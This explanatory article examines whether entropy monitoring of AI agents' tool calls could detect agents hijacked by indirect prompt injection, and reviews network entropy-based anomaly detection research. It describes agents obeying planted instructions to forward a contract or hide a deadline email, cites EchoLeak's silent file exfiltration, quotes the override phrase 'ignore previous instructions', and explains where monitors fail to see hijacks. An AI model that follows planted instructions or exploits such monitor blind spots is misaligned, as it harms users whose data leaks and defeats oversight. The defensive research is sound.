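# Can entropy monitoring of tool calls detect a hijacked AI agent?

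## What is hijacked tool use, and what can a monitor see of it?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by operating other software, called tools. It might search a mailbox, open files, run code or send messages. Hijacked tool use occurs when someone other than the user steers those operations, usually by planting an instruction in text that the agent reads. Entropy monitoring might detect this. The method comes from network security, where operators measure how concentrated or spread out the addresses and ports in their traffic are and treat a sudden change as a possible attack. A monitor for an agent would apply the same calculation to the agent's requests to its tools. Whether that could expose a hijack depends first on what those requests contain.

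### The agent loop and the tool call

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a survey of 85 security papers, calls a system agentic when a language model can take in its surroundings, plan several steps, invoke outside tools and update its memory from the results. Most agents do this in a loop of thought, action and observation, which an early framework called ReAct made standard. The model receives all the text so far and writes either a final answer or a structured request to use a tool. Ordinary software carries out the request and appends the result to the text, and the model runs again. The point between the model and that software is a natural place for a monitor.

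A tool has a name, a description of when to use it, a definition of the arguments it accepts, and a function that does the work. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) write the agent's choice of tools at step *i* as *T_i* = select(*S_i*, *D*), where *D* is the set of tool descriptions and *S_i* is the context, meaning everything the model can see at that step. The chosen tools then run, and their output is added to the context for the next choice. The formula shows a weakness, because *S_i* contains both the user's request and whatever the tools have returned, including text written by strangers, without distinguishing between them.

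A tool call is one such request, together with its tool name, arguments and returned result. A session is all the calls an agent makes on one task, in order.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), published by Anthropic in November 2024 and since adopted by other developers, gives tool calls a common format. The agent's side requests a list of tools from a server, then sends each call as a short message with the tool's name and arguments, and receives the result or an error. Because the format is the same for a mailbox and a database, one recorder between the agent and its servers can log every call that passes through, whatever model the agent uses. Calls that take another route, such as those to tools built into the agent, need separate logging. Some tools are also so general that a monitor can learn little from their names. For example, a coding agent may do most of its work through a single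 tool that runs shell commands.

### One hijacked session

Suppose an office manager asks her email agent to summarise a thread about a supplier's contract. One message, from an outsider, contains an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the contract to an outside address. The agent forwards it, then writes a good summary. The session's log might look like this, though a real log would not include the last column.

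| Step | Tool and arguments | Result | Whose goal the step serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_mail: "supplier contract" | one thread found | the user's |
| 2 | read_thread: that thread | text of five messages, planted line included | the user's |
| 3 | open_attachment: the contract | text of the contract | unclear: a good summary might need it |
| 4 | send_email: outside address, contract attached | "sent" | the attacker's |

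Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker leaves an instruction where the agent will read it, instead of addressing the agent directly. Step 4 is a hijacked step, a tool call that serves the attacker's goal rather than the user's. Anthropic uses nearly the same example in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, and points out that the attacker doesn't need to choose a particular victim, since one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

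A monitor can use two kinds of features from the log. Metadata features are the tool names, counts, order, sizes and times. Content features come from the text of the arguments and results, such as the recipient's address or the planted sentence. A company may well keep only the metadata, because a full log would duplicate everyone's mail. The log would then record step 4 only as "send_email, one attachment, 10:42", which looks like the emails with attachments that this agent sends every day.

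Even a full log lacks the most important fact, which is whether the user asked for the call. If the manager had asked the agent to send the contract to her lawyer, the log would contain a call of exactly the same form. Her request would distinguish the two cases, but it goes to the model and not to the mail server, so a recorder between them never receives it. The model's written reasoning might also help, but Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that the leading providers typically keep the raw reasoning from users. The researchers also consider tool histories too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively.

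Their own email scenario is harder to spot than the contract example because no document leaves the company and no strange address appears. A user asks for urgent messages, and a spoofed marketing email induces the agent to mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The team deliberately chose harmful actions related to what the agent was already doing. They left varying the closeness of that relation to later work, so their scenarios cannot show how common such closely related hijacks are outside a competition.

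*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recorded hijacked and unhijacked runs of nine small open-weight models on simulated banking tasks. In the hijacked runs, the first action differed from the benign run in 8% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. These figures are limited evidence of how far hijacked sessions depart from normal ones, because an agent often makes its first call before it has read anything planted, and later calls may differ even when the first ones match.

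The same researchers found higher entropy in hijacked runs, but they measured the model's uncertainty over its next word. Measuring that uncertainty requires access to the model's output probabilities, and it does not show up in a tool log. Network operators use "entropy" differently, to describe how evenly the values of a logged field, such as tool name or recipient, are spread over many events. An agent could therefore be very uncertain about step 4 and still produce an ordinary-looking log.

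### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

A defender can look for known attacks or for unusual behaviour. To catch known attacks, the defender searches for a list of patterns, such as the phrase "ignore previous instructions". This gives few false alarms but only works on attacks that someone has already seen. Dziemian and colleagues found five templates that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes of wording. One succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models, so a filter for it would be worth having. But the five templates together account for 117 of the benchmark's 2,679 attacks.

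Anomaly detection starts with activity that is presumably normal. The defender learns a baseline from it, such as which tools the agent calls, how often, and whom it writes to, and flags whatever departs from that baseline by more than some threshold. Entropy monitoring is a form of anomaly detection. The method is attractive because it needs no description of the attack, but it assumes that hijacked sessions look unusual and that few innocent ones do. In the deadline case, the attack was marking an email as read, which is a routine action. Innocent activity can also look unusual, as with the manager's first message to a new law firm.

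Detectors also differ in whether they check an agent's inputs or its actions. Anthropic runs probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and in some products it also runs a classifier that blocks tool calls that look dangerous. An entropy monitor would also check outgoing calls, but it would judge the pattern across many calls rather than each call separately. Little research covers agents' actions. Of the papers in the survey by Hossain and colleagues, 66% concern inputs, such as injected text, and 4.7% concern actions, such as tool misuse.

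To compare detectors one needs a few standard measures. Take an invented week in which an agent runs 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked sessions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign sessions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All sessions | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of hijacked sessions that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign sessions that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. A detector with a false-positive rate of only 5% can therefore be wrong in about three of every four alarms, because benign sessions far outnumber hijacked ones.

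Most detectors give each session a score and flag it as suspicious if the score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more hijacks but also flags more benign sessions. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random hijacked session above a random benign one. The 20 hijacked and 980 benign sessions in the table form 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs. If the hijacked session has the higher score in 17,640 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on how rare hijacks are, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how many false alarms one would produce in practice.

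### How often injections succeed

The number of hijacked sessions a monitor could find depends partly on how often injections succeed, which in 2026 varies widely with the model and the attacker. The largest public measurement comes from a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Dziemian and colleagues counted about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and 8,648 successes, roughly 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was 4.82% across the tool-use scenarios. The researchers treat these rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack, because participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which call they had to provoke. The rates are per attempt, so an attacker who can try repeatedly has a higher chance of succeeding at least once.

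Those models are now about a year old. Gray Swan repeated the competition through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and Gray Swan builds a benchmark from attacks that transfer well between models. On that benchmark, Anthropic's September card reports an attack success rate against Fable 5.1 of 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after fifteen. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate after fifteen attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

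A low rate like this holds only for the attacks tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts for Anthropic's earlier Opus 5 at its release. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, probably because the benchmark had since gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The same card describes a harder test, for which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same coding scenarios it then attacked. The attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and in 12.80% with Anthropic's probes switched on. Without the probes, every success came through an older model to which safety classifiers had diverted the request, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. This distinction matters little to the user, because the product includes the diversion.

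Hijacks remain common in cheaper and smaller models. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, an AI judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised on average, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 8.4% and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 41.9%. Haiku also completed only 52.6% of its legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 75.0% without one. An attack can evidently disrupt an agent without hijacking it, and an anomaly detector might well flag those sessions too. Between 82% and 100% of attacks succeeded against the open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters.

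None of these figures measures how often anyone attacks a working agent. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are building injection tools. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a large firm has also tried injection. As an anti-abuse measure, Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions, and in December 2026 it said it would stop. This doesn't establish that any agent complied.

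The best-documented case in a commercial product is probably still EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers disclosed in June 2025. Carefully written emails could get past the assistant's guardrails and, as Zhu and colleagues summarise it, trigger the silent exfiltration of sensitive files. The attack was demonstrated on a live product, but Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. Copilot did not exceed its permissions, because searching a user's mail and files is its job. The data left through an image link in the assistant's answer, which the user's browser loaded automatically. A log of Copilot's tool calls would have contained an ordinary search and no outgoing message, whereas a monitor in the contract example could at least notice an outside recipient.

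## How does entropy reveal an attack in network traffic?

A company that logs its agent's tool calls without their text has roughly the kind of information network operators have worked with for decades. Backbone networks, which connect other networks, carry too much traffic to store, so their operators usually keep only a sample of the addressing information.

### Flow records and port scans

Computers send data over the internet in packets. Each packet's header gives a source and destination address, which identify the two machines, and a source and destination port, which are numbers that identify the programs using the connection. Web traffic often goes to port 80, for example, and mail to port 25. The internet standard *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass a point in the network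 during a certain interval and share certain properties. Traditionally those properties are the two addresses, the two ports and the transport protocol. A flow record lists them along with measurements such as the total number of bytes, but leaves out the packets' contents.

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2005), in *Mining Anomalies Using Traffic Feature Distributions*, used only four of these fields, the two addresses and the two ports. For each field, they counted how often each value occurred in a five-minute window. These counts form the field's feature distribution. They argued that most attacks and faults disturb these distributions, even when the attack or fault adds little traffic.

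In a port scan, for example, someone tries many ports on one machine to learn which programs will respond, so destination ports become dispersed while destination addresses become concentrated on the target. A network scan tries one port on many machines, as a worm does when it looks for computers to infect, so the ports become concentrated and the addresses dispersed. A denial-of-service attack floods one machine with traffic, which concentrates the destination addresses.

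During one port scan in the data, traffic on the affected part of the network went to about 500 different ports in a single window, compared with about 40 in a typical window. The busiest port received roughly 30 packets in both, but the packet count for the busiest address rose from about 30 to more than 500. The scan is still hard to see on a plot of total packets, where the scale runs to 2,500 per window, or on a plot of bytes. Scanning packets are small, and a few hundred more are hard to distinguish from normal variation in traffic.

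### Sample entropy

Sample entropy turns a feature distribution into a single number. If value *i* occurs *n_i* times among *S* observations, its share is *p_i* = *n_i*/*S*, and the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p_i* log₂ *p_i*.

Entropy is 0 when every observation has the same value. With *N* different values, it reaches its maximum of log₂ *N* when all of them are equally common.

If 8 of 16 packets go to port 80, 4 to port 443, 2 to port 25 and 2 to port 53, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is then 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits, compared with a maximum of 2 bits for four ports.

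Suppose a window contains 10,000 packets in the same proportions, and a scanner adds 500 more, each to a different unused port. Traffic rises by 5%, but the entropy of the destination ports rises by 35%, from 1.75 to about 2.37 bits. The scan has a large effect because each packet contributes log₂(1/*p_i*), which is large for rare values. The effect on addresses is usually smaller. If the original 10,000 packets were spread evenly over 1,024 machines, and all 500 scanning packets went to one of them, the entropy of the destination addresses would fall only from 10 to about 9.8 bits.

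Entropy also varies when there is no attack. Lakhina and colleagues found that it tends to rise with the volume of traffic, because a larger sample contains more distinct values. A monitor therefore needs a baseline for the entropy expected at a given time.

The simplest monitor compares the entropy of each field with a historical baseline or a fixed threshold. *Cyber Dynamics I* (2026) describes this design as typical. The idea is old, and a review in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) credits Wagner and Plattner with showing that the entropy of packet sizes and source addresses can expose worms and floods. *XAI-SDN* (2026), a flood detector for centrally controlled networks, still uses entropy. It calculates the entropy of eight fields and gives the results to a classifier along with 80 other traffic statistics.

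*XAI-SDN* treats low entropy as a sign of a flood and high entropy as a sign of normal, varied traffic. This rule is reasonable for a flood from one machine, but Lakhina and colleagues found that in floods from many machines at once, the entropy of source addresses was unusually high and only that of destination addresses was low. A monitor meant to detect several kinds of attack therefore has to look for both rises and falls in entropy, preferably in several fields together.

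### The subspace method

Lakhina and colleagues did this with a technique from industrial process control, where engineers use it to find faults in chemical plants. Their unit of analysis was all the traffic that enters a network at one access point and leaves it at another. They call this an origin-destination flow, but it is far larger than the flow in a flow record, so "route" is a less confusing name. The procedure has five steps:

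1. Calculate the entropy of each of the four fields on each route in each five-minute window. This gives one time series per route and field. Abilene, a network that connected American universities, had 11 access points and therefore 11 × 11 = 121 routes.
2. Make a table for each field, with a row for every window and a column for every route, and put the four tables side by side. For Abilene the result is one matrix with 4 × 121 = 484 columns. Three weeks of data fill 6,048 rows.
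3. Scale the four blocks so that each has the same total energy, meaning the sum of its squared values. Otherwise the field with the largest numbers would dominate.
4. Use principal component analysis to find the few combinations of columns that account for most of the variation. The researchers kept ten, which captured 85% of the variance. These ten define the normal subspace.
5. Split each row *h* into a part that lies in the normal subspace, *ĥ*, and a residual, *h̃*, so that *h* = *ĥ* + *h̃*. Raise an alarm if the squared length of the residual, ‖*h̃*‖², exceeds a threshold.

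The fourth step is easiest to understand with two columns. Suppose the entropy of destination ports on two routes always rises in the morning and falls at night. If we plot one series against the other, the points lie close to a sloping line, which is the normal subspace. A window with a high value on one route and a low value on the other lies far from the line, even if each value is normal by itself. The daily cycle moves points along the line, so it causes no alarm. The same geometry applies with 484 columns and ten components.

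This arrangement works well for scans because a port scan raises one entropy and lowers another on the same route in the same window. The residual combines these small shifts into a larger one.

After an alarm, the method looks for the route responsible so that the operator knows where the problem is. For each route, it calculates how much of the departure from normal a change in that route's four entropies alone could explain, then selects the route that explains the most. If the unexplained part is still above the threshold, it looks for a second route.

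The sign of the residual is a clue to the type of event. Lakhina and colleagues scaled each anomaly's four residual entropies so that only their relative sizes mattered, then averaged them for each type of anomaly. In this table, negative numbers mean a field was more concentrated than usual, and positive numbers mean it was more dispersed.

| Type of event | Source address | Source port | Destination address | Destination port |
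|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan | −0.33 | 0.07 | −0.41 | 0.70 |
| Network scan | −0.19 | 0.84 | 0.20 | −0.29 |
| Denial of service | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.08 |
| Very large transfer between two machines | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.37 | −0.35 |
| False alarm | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

Source ports had high entropy in network scans because the scanners often used a new source port for each probe. This result was not obvious in advance.

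An automatic clustering procedure used these numbers to separate three known kinds of attack, with 4 errors in 296 cases. It did less well on real anomalies in Abilene, where the largest cluster contained both 159 very large transfers and 13 denial-of-service attacks. Both kinds of event send a great many packets from one place to another, so a flood can have the same entropy pattern as a speed test. The researchers had to check specific port numbers to tell the attacks from the transfers.

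### Results on two research networks

The researchers had three weeks of traffic records from Abilene in December 2003 and three weeks from Géant, a European research network with 484 routes, in late 2004. Abilene recorded one packet in 100 and Géant one in 1,000. For comparison, the researchers applied the same subspace method to packet and byte counts.

| Network | Entropy only | Volume only | Both | Total anomalies |
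|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 258 | 152 | 34 | 444 |
| Géant | 461 | 464 | 86 | 1,011 |

The two methods overlap little, so they complement each other. About 130 of the Géant detections came from two long outages or gaps in the data.

Lakhina and colleagues then inspected all 444 Abilene anomalies by hand. They identified 30 port scans and 28 network scans, and reported that the volume method detected none of them. Some of the network scans probed port 1433, which suggests they came from machines infected with a worm that attacked Microsoft's database software. The volume method did better on floods, detecting 16 of the 27 denial-of-service attacks.

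The inspection found 43 clear false alarms, about 10% of all detections by the two methods together. That 10% is the share of alarms that were wrong, not the false-positive rate defined earlier. At most 43 of the 6,048 windows, or about 0.7%, contained a false alarm.

Even the 10% depends on a broad definition of a correct alarm. The researchers wanted to find any unusual event, so they counted equipment failures and sudden surges of legitimate visitors as successes. About half of the 444 detections (221) were very large transfers, mostly routine speed tests by SLAC, a physics laboratory in California. Another 64 were events that the researchers could not classify. Only 85, or 19%, were scans or denial-of-service attacks, though some of the unclassified events later proved to be probable scans. An operator who cared only about attacks would have found most of the alarms useless. In *Streaming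 Estimation of Information-theoretic Metrics for Anomaly Detection*, Bratus, Brody and colleagues also found that monitoring fields independently produced many false positives. They preferred conditional entropy, which measures how predictable one field is from another.

Inspecting a detector's alarms cannot show how many attacks it missed. To measure that, Lakhina and colleagues extracted the packets of two floods and a worm scan from recordings of real attacks on other networks, then added them to a quiet window of the Abilene data, one route at a time. They repeated the test with weaker versions of each attack, keeping only one packet in 10, one in 100 and so on.

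At full strength, the worm scan sent 141 packets a second, about 6.3% of the traffic on an average route, and the detector caught it on every route. At a tenth of that rate, or 0.63% of the traffic, entropy and volume together still caught it on 80% of the routes. Volume alone was ineffective at that level, so entropy must have accounted for nearly all of the detections. Entropy had a smaller advantage against a flood from a single machine, and was only somewhat better than volume when the flood made up 1.6% of the traffic.

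In a longer version of the paper, Lakhina and colleagues also divided a flood from many machines among several routes to the same destination. The method detected every case when the flood came from all 11 possible origins at about 2.5 packets a second each. With a lower threshold, it detected about 82% of floods spread over ten routes at 0.26 packets a second each. The average route carried about 2,000 packets a second, so nobody watching a single route could have noticed the flood. The method could detect it because the same small change occurred on many routes at once.

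The method also worked on incomplete records. Abilene hid the last 11 bits of every address for privacy, which merges up to 2,048 neighbouring addresses into one. When the researchers did the same to a week of Géant data, detections fell only from 132 to 128. Exact addresses evidently mattered little for detecting these attacks, which had large, widespread effects on the distributions.

### Comparing traffic with a baseline

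Two very different distributions can have the same entropy. Suppose 80% of packets normally go to port 80, 15% to port 25 and 5% to port 4899, which some remote-control software uses. If ports 80 and 4899 swap shares, so that 80% of packets go to port 4899, the entropy stays at 0.88 bits because the formula ignores which port has which share. *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2014), a survey, therefore calls entropy a coarse approximation compared with methods that keep the whole histogram.

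Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, does depend on which values are common. If *p_i* is the share of value *i* in the baseline and *q_i* is its share in the current window, then

*D*(*Q*‖*P*) = Σ *q_i* log₂(*q_i*/*p_i*).

In the example, this is 0.80 × log₂(0.80/0.05) + 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.15) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.80) = 3.2 + 0 − 0.2 = 3 bits. It would be zero only if the window matched the baseline exactly.

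*Detecting Anomalies in Network Traffic Using Maximum Entropy Estimation* (Gu, McCallum and Towsley, 2005) describes a detector built on this measure. The detector sorts packets into 2,348 classes by protocol and destination port. These classes combine four protocol classes, including one for SYN packets (the packets that open a connection), with 587 groups of ports, mostly of 10 or 100 neighbouring ports each.

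The baseline is the expected share of each class in normal traffic. Gu and colleagues estimated it from one hour of traffic at the University of Massachusetts, after people had labelled and removed the attacks. The "maximum entropy" in the paper's title refers to this stage, not to the alarm. The procedure starts with all 2,348 classes equally common. It then adds the fact about the training data that most improves the fit, adjusts the model to agree with it, and repeats. At each step the model is the most even distribution consistent with the facts so far, which keeps other assumptions to a minimum. The first fact was that most packets use TCP, the protocol for web pages and mail, and the second was the large share that go to port 80. The procedure stopped after 362 facts, when the relative entropy between the training data and the model was below 0.01.

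The program calculates one term of the sum, *q_i* log(*q_i*/*p_i*), for every class every second. Suppose a class normally has 0.01% of the packets and rises to 2%. Its term is 0.02 × log₂ 200, or about 0.15 bits, well above the researchers' threshold of 0.01. If a class's term exceeds the threshold for more than 30 seconds in a minute, the program raises an alarm and identifies the class.

An operator therefore learns which protocol and ports are responsible, which a single entropy value would not show. A fixed baseline also catches attacks that grow slowly, because the traffic keeps moving further from the baseline. Detectors that look for sudden changes can miss these attacks, because each minute resembles the one before.

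Gu and colleagues tested the detector on six more hours of traffic from the same week. For SYN packets, it found 71 of the 75 anomalies that people had labelled, with one false alarm. Both numbers probably overstate its accuracy, because the people who labelled the data had looked for anomalies among the busiest flows, machines and ports, where this method works best. For traffic of all kinds, the detector also flagged many events that nobody had labelled. In the longer report by Gu and colleagues, these include file sharing, people playing the game Quake II and a data server on a port that had hardly appeared in the training hour. All were unusual but, as far as anyone could tell, harmless.

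Of the four missed attacks, one was a series of connection attempts at only about 6 packets a second, and two were weak, brief port scans that crossed the threshold but not for long enough. Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.002 would have caught both scans, but it would also have caused eight false alarms in an hour that otherwise had none. Reducing the required time past the threshold from 30 to 20 seconds in a minute worked better, catching both scans with one false alarm.

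The fourth was a scan of all the ports on a single machine. This kind of attack stood out clearly in Abilene, but the Massachusetts detector did not count addresses, so it could not detect that all the packets went to one machine. It did count ports, but the scan was spread so thinly over the 587 groups that no class grew by much. Gu and colleagues suggested adding addresses to the classes. Relative entropy is more informative than entropy for the same field, but neither can reveal a change in a field that the monitor does not measure.

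The detector also missed more anomalies when its training data contained attacks. When the researchers trained it on the same hour without removing the attacks, it found 27 of 35 anomalies on the three days for which they give results, compared with 34 when the attacks were removed. It had learned to treat attacks in the training data as normal.

### Why scans and floods suit the method

Scans, worms and floods shift the traffic distribution because they need many similar packets to work. A scanner learns almost nothing from one port, a worm that contacts one machine will probably not spread, and a flood of a few packets does no harm. The Abilene detector caught a weakened worm scan of 14 packets a second on 80% of routes, and even that scan would send about 4,200 packets in a five-minute window.

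The attacker also can't easily make those packets look normal. Lakhina and colleagues point out that forging source addresses, a common trick in floods, makes detection easier because it disturbs the distribution of addresses. To stay hidden, an attacker would have to choose addresses and ports that follow the usual pattern on each route, which they call difficult. For a port scanner, doing so would defeat the purpose of the scan, which is to try ports that the target's normal visitors don't use.

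The hijacked email agent in the contract example has no such need for repetition, because a single call to send_email delivers the document.

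## Where did entropy detection fall short on networks?

Later studies found that entropy monitoring could perform poorly even against scans and floods, the attacks it is best suited to detect. Some of the problems came from the choice of fields and how operators collect data, and the rest came from the limits of entropy as a measure.

### Overlapping fields

The Abilene detector used four entropies, two for addresses and two for ports. *An Empirical Evaluation of Entropy-based Traffic Anomaly Detection* (Nychis, Sekar and colleagues, 2008) examines how much each field adds to detection, using traffic from several working networks. It compares the address and port distributions with the distribution of flow sizes and with degree distributions, which describe how many other machines each machine communicates with.

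The address and port entropies were so closely correlated that they exposed much the same events. The entropies of flow sizes and degrees were less correlated with them and revealed incidents that did not show up in addresses or ports. When the researchers added artificial attacks to the traffic, address and port entropies were of limited use even against scans and bandwidth floods. Detection had worked better on Abilene, where the detector could combine small shifts across 121 routes. Nychis and colleagues advised operators to look beyond addresses and ports and choose distributions that complement one another.

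### Sampling, window length and hidden addresses

Network operators usually reduce their data before analysing it, by sampling packets, merging short time windows into longer ones, or hiding part of each address. *Influence of Data-Reduction Techniques on Traffic Anomaly Detection* measured how much this impairs anomaly detection, using a week of traffic from Abilene and Géant in November 2005 and more than 100,000 combinations of settings. The detector was a Kalman filter, which predicts the next value of each entropy series from earlier values and raises an alarm if the prediction error exceeds a set multiple of its usual size.

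People then looked at graphs of nearly 400,000 alarms and marked the ones that seemed to be noise. The researchers call the share of alarms marked this way the false-positive rate, but it doesn't measure how much benign traffic set off alarms. They did not estimate how many anomalies the detector missed. They calculated that labelling every data point, at one per second, would take one person more than six years.

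At the lowest threshold, six times the usual error, each network produced about 100 alarms a day. About 12% of Géant's alarms and 2% of Abilene's looked like noise. Raising the threshold to eleven times the usual error cut Géant's noise share to 3%, but it also removed 90% of the alarms. On Abilene, three types of anomaly then made up nearly 90% of the detections. Outages and probable floods were the most likely to still be detected. An operator who raises the threshold therefore gets fewer false alarms but detects a narrower range of events.

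Packet sampling reduced the detector's accuracy the most. With fewer packets in each window, entropy varies more by chance, so the detector found fewer real anomalies and raised more false alarms. The less common types of anomaly made up over 30% of Abilene's detections when the network recorded one packet in 100, but only about 5% at one in 100,000.

Longer windows produced fewer false alarms, but brief events disappeared among the other traffic. Fewer than 10% of the anomalies found with 15-minute windows had been missed with 5-minute windows, and 30-minute windows found no additional ones. The researchers advised against windows longer than five minutes.

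When the researchers hid the last 16 bits of each address, which merges 65,536 neighbouring addresses into one, nearly 30% of Géant's alarms were false, but some network scans became easier to see. One scan, which passed through Géant from Greece to Germany, tried neighbouring addresses. It raised the entropy of destination addresses when the monitor counted full addresses, but lowered it when the monitor merged them into large blocks, because the scanned addresses then counted as a single value. Whether entropy rises or falls can therefore depend on how finely the monitor divides the values. The researchers suggested watching several levels of detail at once and treating a rise at one level with a fall at another as a sign of a scan.

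### Unusual and malicious events

The people who labelled those graphs judged only whether a disturbance looked real. *Influence of Data-Reduction Techniques on Traffic Anomaly Detection* separates statistical anomalies (outliers in the data) from traffic anomalies (the attacks and faults an operator wants to know about). Tracing each outlier to its cause would have taken too long by hand, and no automatic method could do it. So an alarm that counted as correct could be a harmless bulk transfer, as about half of the earlier Abilene detections were.

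Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, turned this problem into a general criticism of anomaly detection. Whether unusual activity is an attack depends on what the activity means and what the site allows, and traffic statistics don't include either. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. They also stressed that ordinary traffic varies far more than people expect, so harmless oddities are common, and that every false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

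*Cyber Dynamics I* notes that a burst of backup traffic can resemble data theft, and a wave of software updates can resemble a scan. If a backup and a theft produce the same counts, no formula applied to those counts can tell them apart, so the operator needs other information, such as the backup schedule.

### Different traffic with the same entropy

As the exchange of ports 80 and 4899 showed, entropy does not depend on which value has which share. Distributions with different shares can also have the same entropy. Traffic divided equally among four ports has an entropy of 2 bits, and so does traffic with half its packets on one port and an eighth on each of four others, since 1/2 × 1 + 4 × (1/8 × 3) = 2. An operator who sees only the entropy cannot tell whether one port has come to dominate.

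This weakness causes accidental misses, and attackers can also exploit it. Özçelik and Brooks (2015) showed in *Deceiving entropy based DoS detection* that attackers can deceive entropy detectors badly enough to make them unreliable. Defenders have mainly responded by measuring fields in combination and by making the monitor's calculation hard to predict.

### Conditional entropy

Separate entropies for two fields do not show which values occur together. Conditional entropy does reflect this. Arackaparambil, Bratus and colleagues, in *Distributed Monitoring of Conditional Entropy for Anomaly Detection in Streams*, define it for two fields *X* and *Y* as

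*H*(*X*|*Y*) = *H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*),

where *H*(*X*,*Y*) is the entropy of the pairs. The result is the average uncertainty that remains about *X* once *Y* is known.

Suppose a network has two machines. Normally machine A sends only web traffic and machine B only mail. In a later window, each does both:

| | Normal: port 80 | Normal: port 25 | Later: port 80 | Later: port 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
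| Flows from machine A | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Flows from machine B | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

In both windows, each machine sends half of the flows and each port receives half. The entropy of the machines and the entropy of the ports therefore both stay at 1 bit, and a monitor that tracks them separately detects no change. In the normal window, only two machine-port pairs occur, equally often, so the entropy of the pairs is 1 bit and *H*(port|machine) = 1 − 1 = 0, which means the machine determines the port. In the later window, all four pairs are equally common, so the entropy of the pairs is 2 bits and *H*(port|machine) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

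Conditional entropy still doesn't show which machine uses which port. If machines A and B swapped roles, so that A sent only mail and B only web traffic, the port would still be perfectly predictable from the machine and the conditional entropy would still be 0. Relative entropy calculated over the machine-port pairs would detect the swap.

Arackaparambil and colleagues tried conditional entropy on a wireless network at Dartmouth College. They recorded 41 hours of traffic in windows of 100,000 frames (the wireless equivalent of packets), each about seven minutes long. During that time they ran a known attack on WEP, an old and weak form of wireless encryption. The attack sends clusters of frames from a few machines, each cluster one byte shorter than the last, so those machines suddenly send frames of many lengths. The researchers reported each entropy as a fraction of the largest possible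 value for a window, log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. Multiplying by 16.6 gives the change in bits:

| Measure | Median | During the attack | Relative change | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame length, given the source | 0.0192 | 0.129 | +572% | +1.8 |
| Source, given the frame length | 0.211 | 0.0821 | −61% | −2.1 |
| Source alone | 0.374 | 0.240 | −36% | −2.2 |
| Frame length alone | 0.187 | 0.287 | +53% | +1.7 |

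All four measures changed by similar amounts in bits, and the entropy of the source alone changed the most. The 572% change that the researchers emphasise is so large because a machine's frame lengths are normally very predictable, which makes the starting value small. A low starting value helps if it is also steady, because a detector has to distinguish the attack from ordinary fluctuation. The researchers' graphs suggest that it was fairly steady here and that the attack stood out most clearly in the conditional entropies. But they tested only one attack on one network and did not report a false-positive rate.

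Their case for fewer false alarms rests mostly on argument rather than testing. When a university class downloads a large software package, the traffic changes abruptly, but the usual relations between fields may well stay the same. Bratus and colleagues had made a similar point about changes in traffic during the working day, because these relations depend less on traffic volume. An attacker would also find it harder to preserve these relations than to preserve each field separately, and would have to guess which pairs of fields the defender was watching.

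The number of measures grows quickly as fields are added. Three fields give six conditional entropies, and ten would give 90. On a fast link, exact counts for so many pairs need too much memory, so Arackaparambil and colleagues estimated the entropies with a sketch, a compact table of counters. Several sensors can fill their own sketches separately and then add them together. With 25,000 counters, the average error was about 10%.

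### Randomised histograms

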